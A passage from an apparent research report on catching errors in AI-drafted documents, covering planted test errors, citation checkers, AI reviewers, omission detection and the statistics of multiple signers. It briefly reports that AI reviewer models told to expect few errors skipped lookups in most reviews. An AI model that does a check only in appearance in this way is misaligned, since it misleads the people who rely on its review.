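Reviewing in separate rooms is not enough if both people face the same cause of error. ISMP distinguishes errors that start in one person's head, such as a miscalculation, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as a confusing label. A second person will rarely repeat the miscalculation, but the label can mislead both people. A fluent but false passage in an AI draft is like the confusing label, because every signer reads the same words. For a second signature to add much, the second signer should probably start from the source material, such as the patient's record or the court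 judgments, and see the first signer's conclusions only afterwards.

### Keeping errors frequent enough to expect

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

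In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell them from other objects about as well as when they were common, but were much less willing to report one. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed the effect too. The true effect may be smaller than the average, because small studies reported larger effects, which can mean that weak results went unpublished.

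If reading works in the same way, a doctor who has approved 200 sound drafts can still recognise a bad one, but needs more evidence before objecting and so lets a slightly odd sentence pass. Better AI models would make this worse because errors would be rarer. Biro and colleagues had a similar worry about the physicians in their experiment.

Airports use a countermeasure called Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag and afterwards notifies the screener that the image was a test. Many countries require it. Airports use it mainly to train and monitor screeners, and US screeners who fall below the monthly standard have to retrain.

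In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding images that always contain a target helps people detect targets in the other images. Students looked for a particular letter among similar shapes, and after each added image the researchers told them where the target had been. In one experiment with 32 students, the detection rate for targets in the other images rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

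The improvement was narrow. In another experiment, the students had to look for either of two letters, and when every inserted image contained the same one, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had come to expect, rather than inspecting more of each image.

In other experiments, measures that improved detection also increased false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that one team tried seven remedies for rare-target misses, including having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) compared one reader who saw inserted test images with two readers who saw none, keeping each reader's workload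 the same. With images designed to resemble tumours, inserting test images raised both detections and false alarms. Readers distinguished targets from harmless spots about equally well under both arrangements, so Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their experiments were small, with 14 initial readers each.

Planted errors could serve the same purpose in document review, but the evidence above comes from people searching images, and reading for meaning may work differently. Becker's results imply that the planted errors would have to resemble the real ones. A law firm that planted only invented cases might train its lawyers to look up citations but not to notice when a draft misreads a judgment. Omissions would need separate tests, in which software removes a necessary passage from the draft.

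The fake gun in an airport test appears only on the screener's monitor, but a planted error sits in text that somebody is about to sign. Software would have to restore the correct text before the document left the office, and one failure would put a deliberate falsehood into a court filing or a patient's record. Readers might also stop looking once they had found the planted error, as some journal reviewers seem to do after finding a fatal flaw.

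Caruso and colleagues found a larger rare-target effect when people learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because they kept being told there was nothing to find. A hospital should therefore tell doctors whether they caught the planted errors, but not confirm each sound draft they approve.

Even if nobody read more carefully, the scheme would still be useful for measuring the detection rate in ordinary work. If a hospital planted 50 errors in a doctor's drafts over a year and the doctor corrected 30, the estimated rate would be 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. That estimate is rough, but the hospital would learn much more from it than from counting edits.

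### Answering before seeing the draft

A reviewer who commits to an answer before reading the AI's draft has an independent opinion to test it against.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs meant to make people think when an AI gives them suggestions. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

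The table shows what happened in choosing the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

| | Followed the AI's error | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Designs that prompt thinking | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The designs helped, but people still did worse than those who had no AI to mislead them. The experiment also does not show that answering first is what helped, because the three designs did not differ significantly and the figures combine them. A 30-second wait may work as well. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, the designs made little difference to accuracy. Participants chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without.

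People found the designs that required extra thinking more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A hospital that picks its drafting tool based on doctors' preferences could easily reject the safest one. The designs were also more helpful to people who like demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who got the whole answer right, including the replacement ingredient, rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

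Choosing an ingredient takes seconds, but writing a brief takes days, so a lawyer who had to write one before seeing the AI's version would save no time by using the AI. Before reading the draft, a reviewer can instead list the two or three diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss, or the cases that any competent brief on the question would cite. Such a list would be especially useful for catching omissions. A physician who had written down "diabetic emergency" after reading about the sick child would have found it harder to approve advice about a stomach virus.

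However, that reasoning is based on work with pictures of food. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), which adapted these designs for people writing with AI-generated text, treats their effectiveness there as an open question.

### Links from claims to sources

A drafting tool can link each sentence to the passage that supports it. If this cut the time to look up a reference from two minutes to 20 seconds, looking up all 67 references in the South African policy would take about 22 minutes instead of two and a quarter hours. Reviewers would still need more time to decide whether each source supports the claim.

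*When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a paper on showing chatbot users how reliable an answer is, describes earlier work in which people who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on an AI's answer. They still relied on the AI too much in some cases.

Most people do not follow the links in AI answers. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several AI chat systems. Participants paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They remained highly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate. In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), people using AI search tools tended to click on a single source, while people using an ordinary search engine hovered over 12 on average. Part of the difference is because the AI tools cited only about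 three sources per answer.

Citations that nobody checks may do harm by creating unwarranted trust. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed the irrelevant citations, or people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

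These were ordinary users who had nothing to sign. A lawyer facing a fine would probably open sources more often, although the lawyers in the sanctions cases had not opened theirs. A firm could build the tool to prevent anyone from signing before opening every source, but this would not ensure that they read the sources.

Links from the draft to the source also don't expose omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. To expose them, the tool has to start from the source and mark what the draft leaves out, as Bedi and colleagues' software did for clinicians reviewing AI-written summaries.

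### Which measures have the best evidence

The table ranks the measures by how well the evidence shows that they help people catch errors.

| Measure, best supported first | What people checked in the main tests | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Specific items to check | Manuscripts written by people | The usual reviewers had a different task |
| Independent second check | Medicines in simulations | Little sign of benefit on wards |
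| Inserted test errors | Letters and simple images | Reading may work differently |
| Answering first | Pictures of meals, with AI suggestions | Other ways to prompt thinking worked as well |
| Links to sources | Answers from AI chatbots | Few people follow them |

The order of the top two is debatable. Randomised trials support second checks but not COBPeer, yet COBPeer's advantage is so much larger that the unequal comparison is unlikely to explain all of it. Specific questions also failed to help in one replication of the software inspections, so a list that works for trial reports may not work for contracts. Inserted errors rank above answering first because several experiments support them, though the experiment on answering first is closer to sign-off in that its participants could see an AI's suggestion.

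The evidence from AI-written text is mostly about links, the measure with the least support, and most of it comes from studies of chatbot answers that nobody had to approve. In the test closest to real sign-off, by Bedi and colleagues, marking likely omissions in AI summaries did not clearly improve what clinicians found or added.

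## Checks by software and AI reviewers

Software can do some of the checking that signers skip. The simplest tool is a citation checker, which extracts the references from a draft, searches for each one in publication databases and marks those it cannot match. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes one that runs offline in seconds on an ordinary laptop.

A match shows that the source exists, but not whether it supports the claim or whether the list is missing sources.

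### How accurate citation checkers are

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five openly available checkers on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, such as a wrong title, mismatched authors or a source they could not trace.

| Checker | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
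|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

HalRef flagged sound references about as often as faulty ones, so its flags didn't help identify the faulty ones. It is built to read papers in the layout of one group of conferences, which may explain the result. Badalova and Mayr found that checkers often misread references in PDF files and search incomplete databases. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document.

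*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) describes a much larger test, built mostly from references to machine-learning papers. The crudest method tried checked whether a reference's DOI, the permanent identifier many papers have, leads anywhere. It caught only 21.8% of the faulty references, partly because a fabricated reference can carry a real paper's DOI. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of the sound ones.

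Language models did better even without looking anything up, relying only on their training. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the sound ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught about as many but wrongly flagged 70.2%. Models also tend to wrongly flag references to papers that were not in their training data. On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76%.

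Giving Sonnet 4.6 a lookup tool raised its detection rate to 99.0%, but its false-alarm rate rose to 43.1%. Kim and colleagues attribute the false alarms to models flagging a reference as soon as one database has no record of it, even though every database lacks some real papers. The best results came from running a rule-based checker first and passing only the undecided references to a model, which gave a detection rate of 99.0% and a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. Kim and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on performance because they developed the checker alongside the test.

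When invented references are rare, even a low false-alarm rate means that most flags are wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 references are invented, the 2% that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference. At its measured detection and false-alarm rates, Sonnet 4.6 would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag 158 real ones, so only about one flag in ten would be correct.

The flags are still useful to someone checking their own draft. At two minutes each, looking up the 176 flagged references takes about six hours, compared with 33 hours for all 1,000, though it misses two invented ones. But a journal or court that treated each flag as proof of misconduct would mostly accuse innocent people.

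Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real can be less accurate than guessing. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with online search judged whether 100 references were valid. Half were invalid, and the models got 38% right on average. The best model got 56% right by rejecting nearly everything, including 88% of the valid references.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

A lookup can confirm that a cited source exists, but many existing sources don't fully support the claims they are cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examines 4,649 citations to existing sources, taken from three AI models' answers to biomedical questions. The source fully supported the claim in only 37.4% of cases, supported part of it in 46.7%, and did not support it at all in 15.9%. The exact shares are uncertain because AI models made these judgments, and a second model put the share with no support at 10.6%.

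One reason is that a model may cite a source it didn't use to write the sentence. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes research on a model that answers from retrieved documents. In that research, the presence of a citation did not establish that the statement came from the cited passage.

A citation checker helps a lawyer keep the promise in New York's model rule that a filing contains no fabricated cases, but it doesn't help the lawyer meet the duty to represent the cited cases correctly.

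### AI reviewers given planted errors

Researchers have begun to test AI reviewers the way medical journals tested human ones. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The models caught nearly all of his first set of errors, so he made the test harder, partly by deleting necessary passages.

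The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors for about 30 cents a paper. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. The other commercial tool, Refine.ink, caught 57 and cost about $50 a paper, but it also found the most errors that the other systems missed. A University of Chicago team planted errors in papers from eight subject areas and got a similar best result of 71.6%.

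These rates are far above the 25% to 34% that journal reviewers achieved in most tests, but the comparison overstates the software's advantage. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 on each, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong. A human reviewer who made that many comments would probably catch more planted errors too. Some of the comments about other passages may have been right, since the original papers also had faults, but an author would have to read all 51 to find out.

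All the systems together caught 93 errors. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so a different model is a better second check than another run of the same one. But the models also missed some of the same errors. If each had missed errors independently of the others, the eleven versions and tools that Litvak lists would together have caught almost every error.

The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every exclusion of participants. Without that statement, a careful reviewer should ask whether the researchers left out results they did not like.

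Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found much lower rates. He planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to the ICLR conference and left in place the evidence a reader would need to detect each one. For example, an abstract might give a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results gave 2.25. Two models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. They caught 22.2% when also told to check the abstract's numbers against the results and the descriptions of figures against the figures.

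Both models were older and weaker than the best ones in Litvak's test, which probably explains much of the gap. When given only the text, they also scored papers about 7 out of 10 on average, whether human reviewers had given them an average of 3.4 or 6.8. Half of these reviews described figures that the models had not received.

The benefit of a specific instruction may persist in newer models. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, two such models working in sequence flagged a median of 16.5 formal errors per document. They also flagged content errors that human reviewers had missed, including invalid scoring formulas. They did this only when told to act as auditors. When asked to update a guideline, models copied existing errors, such as an invalid clinical trial number. A signer who asks an AI system to improve a draft therefore cannot assume that the system has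 also checked the draft for errors.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses in which people involved in the AAAI-26 conference preferred AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy. But satisfaction is a poor measure of AI reviewers, as it was of AI drafts.

### Errors that had passed a senior doctor

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, used 95,582 real radiology reports from a Chinese hospital, which junior radiologists had drafted and senior ones had reviewed. Two experienced radiologists then reread the reports and found that 4.6% still contained at least one error.

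Qwen3, an openly available model, flagged 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of its flags were right. Wang and colleagues also gave 300 of the faulty reports to three other radiologists. The model found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, compared with 45% to 67% for the radiologists. The model took about 6 seconds per report, while the radiologists took about a minute.

The radiologists look worse than they were because they had to classify each error, and noticing one but choosing the wrong category counted as a miss. Some would probably have caught more in their own department, where they could look at the scans. Still, the model is so much faster that a hospital could run it on every report before it is signed.

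Qwen3 even found 96% of the omissions. But in these cases, one half of a report mentioned something that the other half left out, such as a nodule in the findings that was missing from the conclusion, so the model could detect the omission by comparing the two halves. The test did not cover information missing from both halves.

### Why models miss omissions, and a partial remedy

Fox and colleagues tested whether a language model can detect what is missing from a clinical note when it also has the transcript of the consultation. They first repaired the notes and checked them against the facts in the transcript. They then made copies with one error each, removing a fact in 293 and adding or altering something in 202.

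The first measure was how often the model gave the flawed copy a lower score than the original, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Across eight ways of asking the question, the model's result was 0.79 to 0.94 for additions and alterations, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

In practice a hospital has one note and no perfect copy to compare it with. When notes were scored one at a time, the best scoring method flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, barely better than flagging at random. Asking explicitly about missing information, taking eight votes and having software rewrite the instructions all failed to produce a usable check.

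Fox and colleagues attribute this gap to the familiar problem that nothing in the text points to an omission. However, the physicians who checked AI-drafted messages did not show the same gap.

The remedy is to turn the open question "is anything missing?" into many small questions about things that should be there. It works in four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the clinically important facts. In the test it listed about 39.
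2. Another model removes facts that are duplicates or that the transcript does not support, and grades the rest by how serious it would be to leave them out.
3. For each remaining fact, a model answers whether the note contains it. The software then looks again for any fact that seems to be missing.
4. The software flags the note if a fact graded critical is missing.

This method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes. It detected 39.7% of omissions graded critical. Each flag names the missing fact, such as an antibiotic allergy, so a doctor can check whether it belongs in the note without rereading everything.

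The last step matters because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. By the model's count, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On a smaller set of notes, flagging notes with a low average caught 7.6% of the omissions. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same number of false alarms.

A cheaper version combines the listing and checking in one long prompt to a model that can reason before answering. It caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission, with 6.2% false alarms, and cost about 5 cents a note instead of 45. But it returns only a score, so the doctor still has to find what is missing.

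Both versions still miss errors. When a note lost the main statement of a fact but repeated the fact elsewhere, the four-step method caught none of 57 cases and the cheaper one caught 4. The four-step method is also poor at detecting invented content, because an invention doesn't remove any fact from the list. A hospital would need a separate check for invented content.

False-alarm rates rose steeply on 261 real notes from commercial AI scribes. The four-step method flagged 51.7% of notes with a verified omission, but also 22.4% of notes in which a panel had confirmed no error. The cheaper version flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these alarms may have been justified, since real notes leave out many small things and the panel applied a strict standard. After Fox and colleagues reset the threshold, the cheaper version caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions and had a false-alarm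 rate of 5.2%.

The method resembles COBPeer, the form that helped beginners find gaps in trial reports, except that software writes the checklist from the source. It would not reveal that a legal brief omits a precedent if none of the documents the lawyer gave the software included that precedent.

### A model that reviews its own work

The easiest AI reviewer to set up is the model that wrote the draft. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) compares self-review with review by other models on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, attempted each problem once. A reviewer then accepted or rejected the answer with a written critique, and Flash-Lite could revise a rejected answer once.

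| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b, from OpenAI | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta | 4% | 0% | 52% |

The model found most of its own errors, but the gain of 6 percentage points could be due to chance. It rejected 59 answers but repaired only 9 wrong ones. The OpenAI model rejected 28 answers, which led to 12 repairs and didn't make any right answers wrong. Its gain of 12 percentage points was statistically significant.

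Self-review would have done more damage if the model had always acted on its own reviews. It wrongly rejected 18 correct answers but kept 15 of them. It changed the other three to wrong answers.

This is weaker evidence for choosing another company's model than it first appears. The two reviewers' final accuracies did not differ significantly (p = 0.238). The OpenAI model may also have been better at mathematics, in which case ability mattered more than coming from a different company. Review by Llama, which also came from a different company, brought no improvement. Litvak found that different models catch different errors, which is a separate reason to use another model if it is competent at the task.

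Tanveer's result also shows how false alarms can cancel out the benefit of a high detection rate, since a signer who trusts wrong flags may change correct passages. False alarms in a short list of citations take a few minutes to dismiss, but each one in a legal argument or treatment plan may take substantial work.

### When a person signs after an AI check

Two trials compared pharmacists alone, an AI system alone and both together. In one, *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 real prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital. Senior pharmacists had judged 62 inappropriate, mostly because the drug did not fit the diagnosis.

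| Reviewer | Inappropriate prescriptions caught | Appropriate ones wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 55% | 6% |
| AI alone | 100% | 10% |
| Pharmacist with AI | 98% | 3% |

The pharmacists dismissed 10 of the AI system's 15 false alarms. They also dismissed one correct alert, which was for the only inappropriate prescription that the pharmacists and the system together missed. The average review took 1.1 minutes with the AI system and 2.3 minutes without it.

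The result is impressive, but it does not show whether the pharmacists would have caught an error that the system missed, because the system missed none. A pharmacist who read only the alerts would have done just as well. Review was also faster for all 213 prescriptions, including the 136 without an alert. The pharmacists may have read those 136 less carefully, or the system may simply have saved them from looking up drug information. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may neglect prescriptions without an alert, and recommend auditing a sample of those prescriptions.

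They also point out that alerts would be less reliable where errors are rarer. At the system's measured accuracy, about 80% of its alerts were right in this sample, where 29% of prescriptions were inappropriate. If only 5% were inappropriate, about 35% of alerts would be right, and pharmacists might start dismissing the correct ones too.

In the other trial, described in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave six pharmacists in Singapore 40 complicated patient cases containing 91 medication errors. The pharmacists found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found only 51% by itself. The differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant, so the trial is weak evidence that the help worked.

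Together, the pharmacists and the model would have found about 74% of the errors if their misses had been independent and the pharmacists had accepted every correct suggestion. The trial does not show how much of the shortfall came from errors that were hard for both to catch, correct suggestions that the pharmacists rejected, or less careful reading.

The pharmacists found a smaller share of dosing errors with the AI system (43%) than without it (52%). Ong and colleagues suggest that the model lacked up-to-date dosing guidelines, and note that wrong AI predictions have also misled radiologists. The drop could be due to chance, since this is one category of error in a small trial, but it is also consistent with pharmacists assuming a dose was safe when the model didn't flag it.

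Older research on automation supports that concern. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites work showing that people pay less attention to what an automated system covers. According to the summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people using such aids also miss problems the aid did not flag. AI reviewers can become similarly lax. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), models told to expect few errors looked nothing up in most of their reviews.

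Whether a doctor can rely on the software's flags alone depends on how good the software is. Suppose a doctor would find half of the omissions in a note and the software finds a third. If the doctor reads as carefully as before, and the omissions the doctor misses are unrelated to those the software misses, together they find two thirds. If the doctor only follows up the software's flags, they find at most a third, which is fewer than the doctor would find alone. With Wang and colleagues' radiology checker, however, a doctor who only followed up the flags could still find more errors than one who read every report unaided.

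A signer who reads the draft before seeing the software's flags can benefit from both their own reading and the flags, but loses most of the time the software would have saved. There is little reason to do this for citations, since the software checks the whole list and the signer can open each source it flags. Reading first is most useful for omissions and for judgments about treatment or law, where the software misses the most.

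None of these trials directly measured whether people check less when an AI system also checks. A hospital could test this with a set of practice prescriptions by withholding some of the system's correct alerts and counting how many of those errors the pharmacists still found. Comparing their results with those of pharmacists who had no AI system would show how much less they checked on their own.

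## How much passes one signature or several

An organisation that adds a second or third signature expects each new reader to catch some of the errors the earlier ones missed. If readers' misses were unrelated, one reader's detection rate would be enough to calculate the share of errors a group should catch. In most experiments, groups of reviewers have caught a smaller share.

### Adding readers

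Suppose each reader catches an error with probability *d*, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all *k* readers miss it is (1 − *d*)^*k*, so together they catch 1 − (1 − *d*)^*k* of the errors. If each reader catches 30% of errors, two readers catch 1 − 0.7² = 51%, three catch 1 − 0.7³ = 66%, and it takes nine to catch at least 95%.

If a reader has a probability *d* of catching each error, the chance that they remove all *n* errors from a document is *d*^*n*. For three errors, that is 12.5% at a detection rate of 50% and 2.7% at 30%. Three independent readers at 30% each would together catch any given error 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% of the time, so they would remove all three errors 0.657³ = 28% of the time.

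The experiment with AI-drafted replies to patients provides a rough check of the formula. According to PcMED Project, the physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average, so the formula predicts that 0.334⁴ = 1.2% of them would correct all four faulty drafts. One of the 20 did, which is 5%. The difference could be luck, or it could arise because some physicians were much more careful than others. For example, if half the readers catch 50% of errors and half catch 10%, the average is 30%, but a randomly chosen reader has a 6.3% chance of catching all three of three errors, compared with 2.7% if every reader caught 30%.

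*Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI tools, uses the same formula for several reviewers and concludes that two or three structured passes catch nearly all defects. If "nearly all" means 95%, two passes would each have to catch 78% of the errors, and three would each have to catch 63%. Few reviewers in the experiments described so far caught that large a share. The formula also assumes that the second reader is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error.

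### Errors that everyone misses

Some errors are harder to catch than others, and those left after the first reading are mostly the hard ones. Suppose each reader has a 55% chance of catching any error in the easier half and a 5% chance of catching any in the harder half. One reader catches 30% of the errors on average, but additional readers help less than they would if every error had a 30% chance of being caught.

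| Readers | All errors equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 9 | 96% | 68% |

If some errors are harder to notice than others, it would take 45 readers to catch 95% of all errors. The first three readers catch nearly all the easy ones, and each further reader has a 5% chance of noticing any given hard one.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the general rule for software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several programmers write the same program separately and using the majority result. They showed that if some inputs are harder to handle than others, the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

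The same mathematics applies to reviewers and errors. Let *m* be the chance that a randomly chosen reader misses a particular error. The chance that two readers both miss an error is the average of *m*², which equals the square of the average *m* plus the variance of *m*. In the example, *m* is 0.45 for easy errors and 0.95 for hard ones, so the average is 0.70 and the variance is 0.0625. Two readers therefore both miss about 55% of the errors (0.49 + 0.0625) and together catch about 45%, as in the table.

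The variance is zero only if every error is equally hard to catch. In practice some errors are harder than others, so readers will miss some of the same ones even if they never speak to each other.

Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi measure the effect in *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*. In their experiments and an earlier one they analysed, teams of three students separately inspected the same specification, which contained planted faults. The table compares the results with those from the nurses who double-checked medicines and from a trial of people screening research abstracts, described in *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*. The last column shows the formula's result if misses are unrelated.

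| Task | One reviewer or team | All together | If misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway control specification, 9 teams | 35.1% | 77.8% | 98.0% |
| Costume shop specification, 7 teams | 38.9% | 83.3% | 96.8% |
| Missile launcher specification, 8 teams | 36.0% | 76.4% | 97.2% |
| Costume shop specification, 8 teams of first-year students | 22.9% | 62.1% | 87.5% |
| Medicines in a simulation, 2 nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
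| Research abstracts, 2 screeners | 86.6% | 97.5% | 98.2% |

In one of the costume shop experiments, all seven teams missed the same 3 of the 18 planted faults, and at least one team missed each of the others. Teams with 40 minutes did about as well as teams with 20.

Kantorowitz and colleagues fitted a simple model to these results. In the model, final-year students never find more than about 80% of the faults, however many teams take part, and first-year students never find more than about 60%. One final-year team finds 36%, two find 50% and three find 58%. If the teams missed faults independently of each other, two would find 59% and three 74%. Adding a more knowledgeable reviewer can therefore catch faults that adding another reviewer with the same background cannot.

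The abstract screeners' results came close to the formula. Each screener had to make a yes-or-no decision on every abstract, so neither could skip one. Looking up every citation in a brief is a similar task, and a second person doing it should catch most of the few bad citations the first one missed.

Reviewers tend to miss the same errors when a text makes sense by itself. *VADE* (2026) describes a system that produces tasks with reference answers for AI agents. A second worker checks an answer by deriving it again from the evidence without seeing the first version. The researchers tried replacing this step with AI inspectors that saw the answer and the evidence together. The inspectors missed 16 of 28 defects in which the analysis was consistent but the evidence also supported a different reasonable answer.

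Overlap between readers is harder to interpret for real errors, because nobody knows how many there are. Cole, Nowbar and colleagues (2015), in *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, had three scientists separately read 100 trial reports, half of them retracted, and look for contradictions. Of the 479 discrepancies eventually found, 299 were noticed by just one of the three scientists, 78 by two and 69 by all three. A senior scientist who joined them to go through the list spotted the remaining 33.

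On average, each of the three scientists found 46% of the known discrepancies. This probably overstates their detection rate, because one more person looking at the reports added 33, which suggests that others remained unseen. The scientists spent a median of 23 minutes per report. Extra readers were clearly worthwhile, but a journal that used three such readers could not assume that their combined list was complete.

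### How long a signer should check

All these calculations use a fixed detection rate. In practice, a signer decides how long to read, and may read less carefully as the AI system improves. *Counting the Bandages*, an October 2026 paper on measuring the time AI saves, models that decision.

The model treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error. With κ = 5 minutes, a reader finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten. Each minute, the reader finds the same fraction of the remaining errors, so the benefit of reading longer keeps shrinking.

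Suppose a fraction *q* of drafts contains an error. After *V* minutes of checking, the chance that an error remains is *q* × e^(−*V*/κ), and the chance of finding it in the next minute is roughly that divided by κ. Finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes, where *c* is the time lost later if the error is missed and *R* is the time needed to repair it now. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance of finding an error in that minute, multiplied by the saving, is greater than one minute.

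The signer therefore stops reading when the chance that an error remains has fallen to κ ÷ (*c* − *R*). This threshold does not depend on the AI system's error rate, *q*, so with a worse drafter the signer reads longer but stops at the same risk.

The paper's example uses κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600 minutes, which puts the stopping point at 5 ÷ 590 = 0.85%. The table shows the result for three drafting systems.

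| Drafts with an error | Minutes of checking | Share of errors caught | Final texts with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 96% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

When the share of drafts with an error falls from 20% to 2%, the signer saves 11.5 minutes per document, but the final text is no more accurate because the signer's detection rate falls from 96% to 58%. This drop does not mean the signer has become careless. The final text improves only when fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, and by then the signer has stopped checking.

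The software company that doubled its output with AI may be an example, since people reviewed a smaller share of its changes but the company did not later revert a larger share.

Making errors easier to find improves the final text. If links to the sources halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the stopping point would fall to 0.42%. The cost *c* also matters, and often somebody other than the signer bears it. If an error would take ten hours of the client's time but only one of the signer's, a self-interested signer would stop at 10% instead of 0.85%.

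### Assumptions and exceptions

The result assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs introduce no new errors, and that there are no false alarms. It also assumes that the signer knows the drafter's true error rate, considers all the later consequences of a missed error, and decides in advance how long to read. If the signer instead stops at the first error found, slightly more errors remain when the drafter is better. An error remains in 0.60% of final texts when 30% of drafts had one, and in 0.84% when 2% did. With a different search curve, the final error rate also changes with the drafter's error rate.

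The most doubtful assumption is that a reader will eventually find any error. The students inspecting specifications found no more faults in twice the time. If the signer could never find a fifth of the errors, 4% of final texts from the 20% drafter would contain one of them, on top of the 0.85%, compared with 0.4% from the 2% drafter. A better drafter does produce cleaner documents in this case, because it avoids some errors that no amount of checking would have caught.

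The result also doesn't hold for checks that a reviewer can finish. For example, opening every authority cited in a brief can bring the remaining risk of an invented case close to zero.

Signers rarely know the drafter's true error rate. In the model, a signer who underestimates it tenfold lets through ten times as many errors, provided the signer still checks at all. In the paper's example, this saves about 12 minutes of work per document but adds 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Overestimating the rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes. A signer who is unsure is therefore better off assuming the higher rate.

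### A test with an AI reviewer

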